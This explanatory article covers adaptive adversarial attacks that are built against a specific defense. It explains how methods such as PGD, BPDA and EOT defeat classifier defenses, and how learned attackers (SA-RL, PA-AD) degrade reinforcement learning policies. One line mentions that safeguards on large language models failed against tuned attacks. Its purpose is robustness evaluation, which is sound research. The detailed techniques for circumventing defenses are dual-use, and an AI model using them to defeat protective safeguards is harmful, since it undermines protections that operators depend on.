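# Adaptive attacks for testing defenses of reinforcement learning policies

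## What is an adaptive attack, and why did classifier defenses need one?

An adaptive attack, which some authors call defense-aware, is designed or trained against one particular defense with knowledge of how that defense works. Machine learning researchers use such attacks mostly to test how well a neural network with an added protective component holds up when an adversary tampers with its inputs. The same network can hold up almost perfectly against an adversary that ignores the component and fail completely against one that takes it into account. The practice developed around image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "truck" or "airplane" to a picture. It is also relevant to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in an environment that returns a numerical reward.

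When a simulated robot learns to walk, the program that controls it is the agent. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation, in this case a list of sensor readings such as joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the trunk. Its policy, the rule that picks an action from an observation, is usually a neural network, and here it outputs a torque for each motor. The simulator then computes a reward, which is higher for forward motion and lower for wasted energy. The return is the total reward over one episode, which lasts until the robot falls or time runs out. If an undisturbed robot collects 3,000 points per episode, its clean return is 3,000.

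The attacker in this example can only add a small error, called the perturbation, to each sensor reading before it reaches the policy. The attacker cannot push the robot or change the simulator's physics. A budget, written ε (epsilon), caps the size of the error, usually separately for each reading at each step. With ε = 0.05, a knee angle of 0.32 radians can reach the policy as any number from 0.27 to 0.37. The policy computes torques for a posture the robot is not in, and a few dozen such steps may tip the robot over. If the return then falls to 400, the attack has lowered it by 2,600 points. The victim is the agent under attack, including every component of its defense.

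Real policies are this fragile. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies for four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then altered the screen images the policies received. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. Converting the image to the ordinary 8-bit format removes changes this small, which suggests rounding the input as a simple defense.

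Suppose the robot's designer rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 before the policy receives it. A defense-unaware attacker ignores the rounding when computing the perturbation, and may find that changing a knee angle from 0.32 to 0.335 is enough to make the policy brake at the wrong moment. Both numbers round to 0.3, so the robot walks on, and the designer reports a return close to 3,000 under attack. An adaptive attacker with the same budget accounts for the rounding and sends 0.36, which becomes 0.4. The designer correctly reported the return under the first attack, but that return overstates how robust the defense is.

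*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack more strictly. The attacker designs the attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, uses knowledge of that defense, and is limited only by the threat model, which states what an attacker may know and change. If the defender then modifies the defense, the attacker must account for the modification too. Most of the work below assumes a white-box threat model, in which the attacker knows the network's structure, its weights and the defense. If a defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values the system will draw.

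### Climbing the gradient

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient: for each input coordinate, the rate at which some objective rises when that coordinate rises a little. For a classifier the usual objective is the loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that is large when the network assigns input *x* a label other than the correct one, *y*. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field:

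$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

*B* is the set of inputs within the budget ε of the original. The attack starts at a random point of *B*, moves every coordinate by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Proj, which clips any coordinate that has moved outside *B*. After some tens or hundreds of steps, the result is often an adversarial example, an input close to the original that the network misclassifies. Taking a single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method, which is older and takes less computation. Huang and colleagues used it on their Atari policies. A policy's actions have no correct labels, so they used the policy's top-ranked action as the label and changed the input to make that action less likely. Finding the most damaging attack on a policy is harder, because the attacker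 has to plan over a whole episode.

Mądry and colleagues placed attack and defense in one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *S* for the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximization is the attack. The outer minimization is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs the attack has perturbed. To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment covered ordinary and adversarially trained networks, where the gradient is a reliable guide. A defense that makes the gradient unreliable also makes PGD unreliable, whether or not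 adversarial examples remain.

### Ten detectors

A test can also mislead simply because its attacker ignores the defense. By 2017 several groups were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, each against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know a detector exists. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has to train a substitute and hope that attacks on it carry over to the original.

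Grosse and co-authors built a detector by retraining a classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner had computed against the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier and succeeded every time. The average distance between the original image and its altered copy rose by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

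Gong and co-authors had trained a separate detection network, which reached 98% against the unaware attack. To beat it, Carlini and Wagner joined classifier and detector into a single function *G* with one class more than the *N* digits:

$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \;\text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

*Z*<sub>F</sub> holds the classifier's raw scores. *Z*<sub>D</sub> is positive when the detector raises an alarm, which gives the extra class the highest score. Otherwise, one of the digits scores highest. An attack that makes *G* output a chosen wrong digit therefore fools the classifier and gets past the detector in one optimization. This attack also succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

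Six of the ten methods proved much weaker than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the more resistant methods ran the network repeatedly with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, and flagged inputs on which the outputs disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt at a joint objective left 60% of their examples detected. They then optimized the sum of the losses over several fixed draws of the dropout, so that each example had to work whichever units were off, and fooled the defense 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have been reported as fairly robust. It did make the attack harder on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes,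 where the necessary distortion was about five times larger, though still invisible to the eye.

### Defenses that hide the gradient

The detectors had mostly been tested against weak attacks. A year later, strong iterative attacks such as PGD were standard in evaluations, and several new defenses appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of them seemed robust because they obfuscated gradients, making them absent, noisy or misleading, so that gradient attacks failed even though successful perturbations existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and their claims held up. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a perturbation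 budget of 0.031, about eight of a pixel's 256 brightness levels.

Athalye and colleagues distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients by their cause, and each has its own remedy. Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical instability. Stochastic gradients arise when the defense draws random numbers at test time, so each gradient computation reflects only one draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense feeds its output back into itself many times. The unrolled loop is equivalent to an extremely deep network, in which derivatives shrink toward zero or grow extremely large.

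**Shattered gradients.** Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, replaces the offending component by a smooth stand-in, but only while the attacker computes the gradient. Let *r* be the component, *f* the network behind it and *s* a differentiable function with *s*(*x*) ≈ *r*(*x*). For a single input coordinate,

$$\frac{d}{dx} L\big(f(r(x))\big) \;\approx\; s'(x)\cdot \frac{d}{du} L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=r(x)}$$

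The forward pass computes the output using the real *r*, and the backward pass computes the derivative using *s*. Many defenses clean up the input without changing it much, so *r*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The identity function *s*(*x*) = *x*, whose derivative is 1, is then good enough.

The robot's rounded knee sensor can serve as a worked example. The policy brakes when the score *u*² − 0.11 is positive, where *u* is the reading it receives, and the attacker wants it to brake. The true reading is 0.32, the budget is 0.05 and the step size is 0.02. For simplicity, the attack starts at the true reading instead of a random point.

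| Step | Altered reading *x* | Rounded reading *r*(*x*) | Brake score | True slope | BPDA slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.8 |

Rounding has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, so ordinary PGD never moves. BPDA takes the slope of the score at the rounded reading, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, multiplies it by 1 in place of the slope of rounding, and steps upward. The first step doesn't change the output. The second moves the reading past the jump at 0.35, and the robot brakes. The perturbation is 0.04, which is within the budget. A random start would have landed above 0.35 one time in five, but it would rarely work if dozens of readings had to cross their thresholds together.

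The stand-in should replace the rounding only in the backward pass. If the attacker replaces the rounding with the identity in both passes, the result is the defense-unaware attack again, which produces a reading of 0.335 that the defense rounds to 0.3. Athalye and colleagues found that substitution in both passes was many times less effective against one defense and useless against another. BPDA also fails when no allowed perturbation would raise the rounded reading. With a true reading of 0.29, the attacker can reach at most 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, so the rounding protects the robot.

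On real images, BPDA removed most of the robustness reported for rounding-like defenses. Guo and co-authors had proposed several input transformations and included bit-depth reduction (rounding of pixel values) and JPEG compression among the baselines. Athalye and colleagues got past both baselines by treating them as the identity function when computing gradients, and they reduced accuracy under the strongest of the transformations to 0%. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and co-authors, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and co-authors had built a special attack for this discrete code, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. With adversarial training added, they had measured 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network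 had been trained against the weaker attack and had learned to resist only that.

A policy can have a zero gradient even without a defense. One of the three algorithms that Huang and colleagues tested, DQN, estimates the future reward of every action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. This hard choice makes the gradient zero for almost every input. To compute the attack, they replaced the hard choice with a smooth softmax over the estimates, but the victim policy still chose actions as before. The DQN policies were then the most vulnerable of the three kinds, though they would have looked the safest if the attack had used the zero gradient.

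**Stochastic gradients.** If the robot's designer adds fresh random noise to each reading, an attacker who computes one gradient has optimized against one draw of the noise, and the victim will make another. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, optimizes the average effect instead. With ω for the random draw,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[f_\omega(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla_x f_\omega(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{\omega_i}(x)$$

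At every step the attacker draws *n* new values of ω, computes a gradient for each, and follows the mean gradient. Athalye originally developed EOT with Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make adversarial images that still work when the angle or viewpoint changes.

Ten random draws per step were enough to get useful gradients against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, and the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Xie and co-authors defended a classifier by resizing and padding each image at random. Their strongest attack targeted a small fixed set of resizing patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran EOT over the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the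 classifier ten times out of ten.

An attacker can sometimes get around **vanishing or exploding gradients** by changing the variable. If a defense cleans each input through a long loop *g*, the attacker looks for a differentiable function *h* whose outputs *g* leaves unchanged, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and searches over *z*. The derivative then never has to pass through the loop. In other cases the attacker can use BPDA. PixelDefend, by Song and co-authors, cleans images with a generative model. They reported 46% accuracy and considered an attack through the whole loop impractical, but an attack with an approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 9%. Defense-GAN, which projects an image onto the outputs of another generative model, was the one defense of the seven that the attacks only partly broke. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among those outputs. A perfect projection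 would have left these examples unchanged, but the projection in use was imperfect and altered them. A BPDA attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

### Thirteen defenses, tested and still broken

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented every one. They attribute the failures to incomplete adaptive tests, but their own case studies record no explicit adaptive analysis for four of the thirteen. The other nine are more instructive because they had been tested adaptively, and the tests failed in quite different ways.

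Some defenses were tested with a suitable attack that was run too weakly. One defense trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its original evaluation used only ten small gradient steps, which left 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. Another attack, which did not exist when the defense was published, eliminated the remaining accuracy.

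Other evaluations averaged the wrong quantity. Mixup inference blends each input with random other samples and averages the predictions. The original evaluation averaged several adversarial examples made with ordinary attacks, which worked no better than a non-adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every attack step, as EOT prescribes. This lowered accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the blending.

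EOT does not help an attacker with the wrong objective, however. A detector named "The Odds are Odd" compares the network's scores for an input with its scores for a noisy copy, assuming that adversarial examples react to noise differently from natural ones. The original evaluation used standard attacks plus EOT. Those attacks produce examples that are either more or less sensitive to noise than natural images, and the detector flags both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the input the same scores as a natural image from another class. Accuracy dropped to 17%, and to 0% once they added EOT to the new objective.

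The k-Winners-Take-All defense deliberately destroys gradient information by keeping only the largest activations in each layer. The full version of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) plots the resulting loss, which stays flat and then jumps when the input changes by a fraction of a percent. The defense's original evaluation relied on the assumption that attacks that query the model without using its gradient are always weaker. The only such attack it included used adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the model. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed slope of the loss from 20,000 small perturbations of each input and followed it for 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy under attack of an adversarially trained network with the defense from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below that of adversarial training alone.

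None of these attacks needed a new technique, and they were simpler than the ones in the defenses' original evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues consider this simplicity the main lesson, because each term added to an objective gives the optimization another way to fail. They advise using BPDA only as a last resort. One detector's original evaluation had balanced four loss terms, using BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues only had to generate a confident adversarial example and move it back toward the original input by binary search. This reduced accuracy to less than 1%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

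"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes from its thirteen case studies that no one can automate adaptive attacks. It gives an informal "no-free-lunch" argument that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. An automated tool is a fixed procedure that makes assumptions, such as that the loss has a usable gradient or that the output is a label and not a rejection. A defense that violates one of these assumptions, even by accident, passes. AutoAttack, the best such tool of the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses. It only partly broke two of them, which the hand-made attacks broke completely. It could not run directly on detectors.

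The statement is an argument, not a proof, and four shared cases are few. Automated attacks can also be useful even if the statement is right. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whether a person or a program found it, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues had already listed signs of a weak attack, such as failing on some inputs even when it may change them without limit. Tramèr and colleagues accordingly treat attacks carried over from earlier defenses as a sanity check, to run before someone studies the new defense and looks for its weakest part. Researchers who tested safeguards on large language models in 2025 found the same pattern. Defenses that had stopped fixed sets of known attacks failed against attacks tuned to them.

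## What changes when the attacked system acts over many steps?

A policy's actions change the situations it faces later, whereas an image classifier labels each picture separately, so an attack on one picture doesn't affect the next. A false tilt reading that does no harm now may leave the walking robot leaning too far forward to recover ten steps later. The attacker's budget also resets at every step. PGD, BPDA and EOT still work on a policy's network, but the attacker must supply the objective they optimize. The attacker wants a low return rather than a high classification loss, and the return depends on everything that happens later, including the attacker's own later moves.

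### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, the probability *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count less. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

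Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this model and named the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It has six components:

$$(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$$

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. The new component, *B*, assigns to each state *s* a set *B*(*s*) of states that the attacker may show the policy instead. As in PGD, *B*(*s*) usually contains the inputs within the budget ε of *s*. The attacker is a function ν that picks one state ν(*s*) from *B*(*s*) at each step. The policy π draws its action from π(*a*|ν(*s*)), while the environment transitions from the true state *s*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans a route around a wall using a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into the wall.

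The model differs from several older ones. A robust MDP assumes the worst case over possible physics, such as a robot's mass or friction, but the agent still observes the true state. In a two-player game, the opponent acts on the environment directly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), observations are faulty, but the errors follow fixed probabilities and are not chosen to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

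### Why the best attack is a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose the policy is fixed after training. At each step, the attacker observes the true state *s* and chooses a false observation *ŝ* from *B*(*s*). The policy receives *ŝ* and samples an action *a*. The environment applies *a* in the true state, moves to *s*′ and returns a reward *r*. The attacker receives a reward of −*r*, observes *s*′ and chooses again.

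The policy makes no decisions of its own in this loop. It is a fixed rule that turns *ŝ* into action probabilities, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that what remains is an ordinary MDP with the attacker as its agent:

| | Victim's problem | Attacker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | *s*, received as *ŝ* | the true *s* |
| Action | *a*, such as a set of torques | *ŝ*, chosen from *B*(*s*) |
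| Transition | *p*(*s*′\|*s*, *a*) | the same, averaged over the actions that *ŝ* induces |
| Reward | *r* | −*r* |

The attacker's transition probability is

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

It depends on *s* and *ŝ* but not on earlier steps, which is the condition for an MDP. To enforce the budget, the proof gives the attacker a very large penalty for any choice outside *B*(*s*). The best policy in this new MDP is the best attack on the old policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow:

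$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here Ṽ(*s*) is the return the victim can still expect from *s* if the attacker does as much damage as possible from now on. The term Ṽ(*s*′), which has no counterpart in attacks on classifiers, makes the attacker weigh the reward lost now against the damage it can do from the next state. In a small environment, one can start from any guess for Ṽ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. It follows that, under mild conditions, there is an optimal attacker that needs no randomness and minimizes the victim's expected return from every state.

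Such an attack can work even when the policy is not a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a grid to a target while avoiding traps, and stored its optimal policy in a table. The attacker could only change the agent's reported position to one of the four neighboring cells, but this was enough to lead the agent into a trap repeatedly. The usual remedy for classifiers is to smooth the network so that similar inputs produce similar outputs, but this does not fix a route that leaves no room for error.

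Unlike the attacker, the victim is not guaranteed to have a policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give an example with three states and two actions. Without an attack, the best policy earns 100 from every state. An attacker that can pass off any state as any other can make this policy take the wrong action every time, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that flips a coin earns 50 with or without the attack. A policy that always takes the first action earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. Under attack, any policy that earns 100 from those two states must take the first action whatever it observes, so it does worse than the coin flip from the third. No policy that acts on the current observation alone is therefore best from all three states.

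### When the defense has memory

A policy that remembers earlier observations can do better than one without memory. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that a victim policy that faces one fixed attacker is in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the best action generally depends on the history. In the grid world, a standard POMDP solver found a controller with eight internal states that earned close to the full reward under attack. However, the attacker had learned to beat the policy without memory and did not adapt to this controller.

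An attacker who does adapt has to take the memory into account. The proof that the attacker's problem is an MDP assumes that the policy's action depends only on the current observation. With memory, the same false observation can produce different actions, depending on what came before. One can restore the MDP by enlarging the attacker's state. Let *m* be everything the victim carries from one step to the next. It may be the internal state of a recurrent network, the contents of a filter, a detector's running alarm score, or the number of the policy that a switching defense is using. Let *u* be the rule that updates it, *m*′ = *u*(*m*, *ŝ*, *a*). The attacker's state is now the pair (*s*, *m*), and its transition probability is

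$$\hat p\big((s',m')\mid(s,m),\hat s\big)=\sum_{a:\;u(m,\hat s,a)=m'}\pi(a\mid\hat s,m)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The reward is still −*r*. Once *s* and *m* are known, earlier steps make no difference, so the existence result still holds, and the best false observation depends on both *s* and *m*. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) likewise write policies as functions of the latest observation for simplicity and note that the methods extend to full histories.

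A filter on the robot's knee sensor shows why *m* matters. Suppose the defense passes on the average of the last two readings, and the policy brakes when this average exceeds 0.34. The true reading stays at 0.30, and the attacker can change each reading by at most 0.05. A single false reading of 0.35 raises the average to only 0.325, so the robot doesn't brake. An attacker who looks only for an immediate effect therefore has no reason to prefer one perturbation to another. But an attacker who tracks the filter can send 0.35 twice in a row, which raises the average to 0.35 and makes the robot brake.

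An attacker with white-box access can compute *m* itself from the update rule and the observations it has sent. Without this access, it has to infer *m* from earlier steps, so it needs its own memory. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a recurrent network as the attacker whenever the victim was recurrent. Memory alone protected the victim very little. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a recurrent policy earned a reward of 5,696 without an attack and −513 under a learned attack, compared with 5,687 and −872 for a policy without memory.

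The threat model can also add memory. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames as one observation. If the attacker may alter only the newest frame, each alteration stays in the policy's input for three more steps and belongs in *m*. If the attacker may attack only a limited number of steps per episode, its state must include the number of attacks remaining so that it can save them for when they do the most damage.

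### Attacks that look at one step

Many published attacks avoid this planning problem by optimizing a substitute objective at each step. For example, the attack by Huang and colleagues makes the policy's preferred action less likely but does not account for which action the policy takes instead, and that action may be nearly as good.

The action-difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues (2020) call Maximal Action Difference, searches for the false observation that changes the policy's output most. If the policy draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ(*s*) and covariance matrix Σ, the attack maximizes

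$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)\quad\text{over }\hat s\in B(s)$$

The attack needs only the policy's weights, not rewards, access to the environment or an estimate of how good an action is. The difference it maximizes is smallest at the true observation, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient attack that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the steps.

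They motivate the attack with a theorem: the loss in value under the best attack is at most a constant α times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause. However, the constant is

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but a policy can lose at most 100. The theorem is therefore informative only if no perturbation shifts more than about half a percent of the policy's action probability. It shows that a policy is safe if its actions barely change, but not that the perturbation that changes them most does the most harm.

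The minimum-Q attack takes the quality of actions into account. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, and a network that estimates it is a critic. Pattanaik and co-authors proposed using the critic to find the perturbation that leads to the worst action:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

A critic-based attack has to give the policy the false observation and give the critic the true one, because the action will take place in the true state. The original version gave both the false observation, and Zhang and colleagues (2020) found the corrected version more successful. The attack needs the policy's gradient and a critic, usually the one used to train the victim.

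That critic can mislead the attacker if it is inaccurate for actions the victim rarely took or if it has obfuscated gradients. A defense can then pass the test because its critic is poor, even though the deployed agent doesn't use the critic. Many training algorithms also produce no Q-function. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used one, only estimates the value *V*(*s*) of being in a state. Some evaluations of PPO agents therefore search for the *ŝ* with the lowest *V*(*ŝ*). This finds an observation that resembles a bad situation, but the action it triggers may be harmless in the robot's actual situation.

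Robust Sarsa, also from Zhang and colleagues (2020), replaces the victim's critic. The attacker runs the fixed policy, records states, actions and rewards, and trains a new critic by minimizing

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes the critic's estimates consistent with the observed rewards. The second sum penalizes the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, because the attack would otherwise follow errors in the critic instead of real weaknesses of the policy. The weight λ balances the two sums. The attacker then runs the minimum-Q attack with the new critic, and so needs the policy's gradient and enough episodes to train the critic.

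The choice of attack can determine whether a policy appears robust. One undefended PPO policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack. Its reward was 4,589 under an attack using the policy's own value function, 4,480 under random noise, and 4,469 under the action-difference attack. Robust Sarsa, with the same budget, reduced it to 914. Testing with only the first three attacks would have made the policy look almost immune.

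### An example with four actions

An attacker that looks at only one step can miss the most damaging attack even if it makes no errors. Suppose the victim has four actions. Action *a*1 ends the episode with a return of 10, *a*2 with 9 and *a*3 with 0. Action *a*4 leads to another state, which is worth 8 if the attacker stops and −40 if the attack continues there. Without an attack, the victim always takes *a*1. The attacker's budget allows three possible perturbations, which move all the probability from *a*1 to *a*2, 30% of it to *a*3, or 20% of it to *a*4.

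| Perturbation | Share of probability moved | Expected return if the attack then stops | Expected return if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward *a*2 | 100% | 9 | 9 |
| Toward *a*3 | 30% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 7 |
| Toward *a*4 | 20% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0 |

The action-difference attacker picks the perturbation toward *a*2 because it changes the victim's behavior completely, but the return falls only from 10 to 9. The minimum-Q attacker compares the returns in the third column and picks *a*3, which lowers the return to 7. An attacker that plans ahead compares the returns in the last column and picks *a*4, which lowers the return to 0, even though this perturbation moves the least probability and would do the least harm if the attack ended after that step.

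Robust Sarsa would not find this attack either. Its critic learns the value of the policy from episodes without an attack, so even a perfect critic assigns 8 to *a*4. Retraining the critic helps when the victim's own critic is inaccurate. Suppose that critic wrongly rates *a*3 at 9.5. The perturbation toward *a*3 then appears to give a return of 9.85, so the minimum-Q attacker chooses *a*2 instead, for a return of 9. With a retrained critic, the attacker chooses *a*3 again if the training episodes include that action.

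The ranking depends on how much damage the attacker can do later. The perturbation toward *a*4 is the strongest whenever the state that *a*4 leads to has a value below −5 under continued attack. Minimum-Q attacks may come close to the optimum in tasks where a mistake has no lasting effect, but they can miss most of the possible damage where a fall or a collision ends the episode, or where the agent can get into a state that is hard to leave.

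In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) sorted the existing one-step attacks into four types, including action-difference and minimum-Q. For each type, they constructed a small MDP to prove that an attack can optimize its own objective perfectly and still not be the most damaging one.

### Attackers that learn

SA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced and Sun and colleagues named, applies the SA-MDP result directly. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation. The program adds the perturbation to the state, clips the result to the budget and passes it to the victim. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then trains the attacker on the recorded states, perturbations, negated rewards and next states. This requires running the victim many times and observing the true states and rewards, but not access to the victim's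 weights or gradients, so a non-differentiable component in the defense does not stop the attack.

The search is hard because it is so large. The attacker has to choose a value for every input coordinate at every step, which is manageable for 17 sensor readings but not for an image. It also has to find plans whose benefit comes late. In the example with four actions, the state that *a*4 leads to is worth about 8 to the victim until the attacker learns to attack there. Early in training, the perturbation toward *a*4 therefore looks like the worst choice, and an attacker that explores too little may settle on *a*3.

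Sun and colleagues reduced the search with PA-AD, short for Policy Adversarial Actor Director. A false observation can only hurt the victim through the action it causes. PA-AD therefore splits the attack into two parts. The director, which learns by reinforcement learning from the negated reward, chooses the action that the victim should take. The actor, which does not learn, searches for the perturbation that makes the victim take it. If the victim always takes its highest-rated action, the actor solves

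$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big]$$

where *â* is the director's choice. This is the same kind of problem as making a classifier output a chosen wrong label. If the victim draws its actions at random, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far as the budget allows. For continuous actions such as torques, the actor minimizes the distance between the victim's action and the director's target.

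In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions, while an SA-RL attacker must choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues proved that the best director combined with a perfect actor is an optimal attacker, but in practice PA-AD's actor takes a single gradient step, and no deep reinforcement learning algorithm is certain to find the best director. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the victim's gradient. If a defense hides that gradient, the director may choose the right action but the actor may fail to induce it. An adaptive version then needs BPDA, EOT or a gradient-free search inside the actor.

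Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on undefended PPO policies for simulated robots, with the same budget for every attack on a given robot. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot (number of readings) | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (17) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
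| HalfCheetah (17) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (111) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Under Robust Sarsa, Ant and HalfCheetah nearly stop moving and keep a small positive return. Under the learned attacks they run the wrong way, and the environment deducts points for this. PA-AD has its largest advantage over SA-RL on Ant, which has by far the most readings in its observation. SA-RL does better on HalfCheetah, so an evaluation that runs only one of the two can miss the stronger attack.

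The gap is much wider with images. In the game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, a DQN policy scored 21 without an attack. When each pixel could change by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy scored 20 under SA-RL, 15 under action-difference, 14 under minimum-Q, −10 under the attack by Huang and colleagues, and −21 under PA-AD. The two learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, had trained for the same number of steps, but SA-RL had not found a useful attack by then. The ranking of the one-step attacks also varies from game to game. Against a Seaquest policy trained with another algorithm, action-difference was stronger than the attack by Huang and colleagues, reducing the score to 46 compared with 356.

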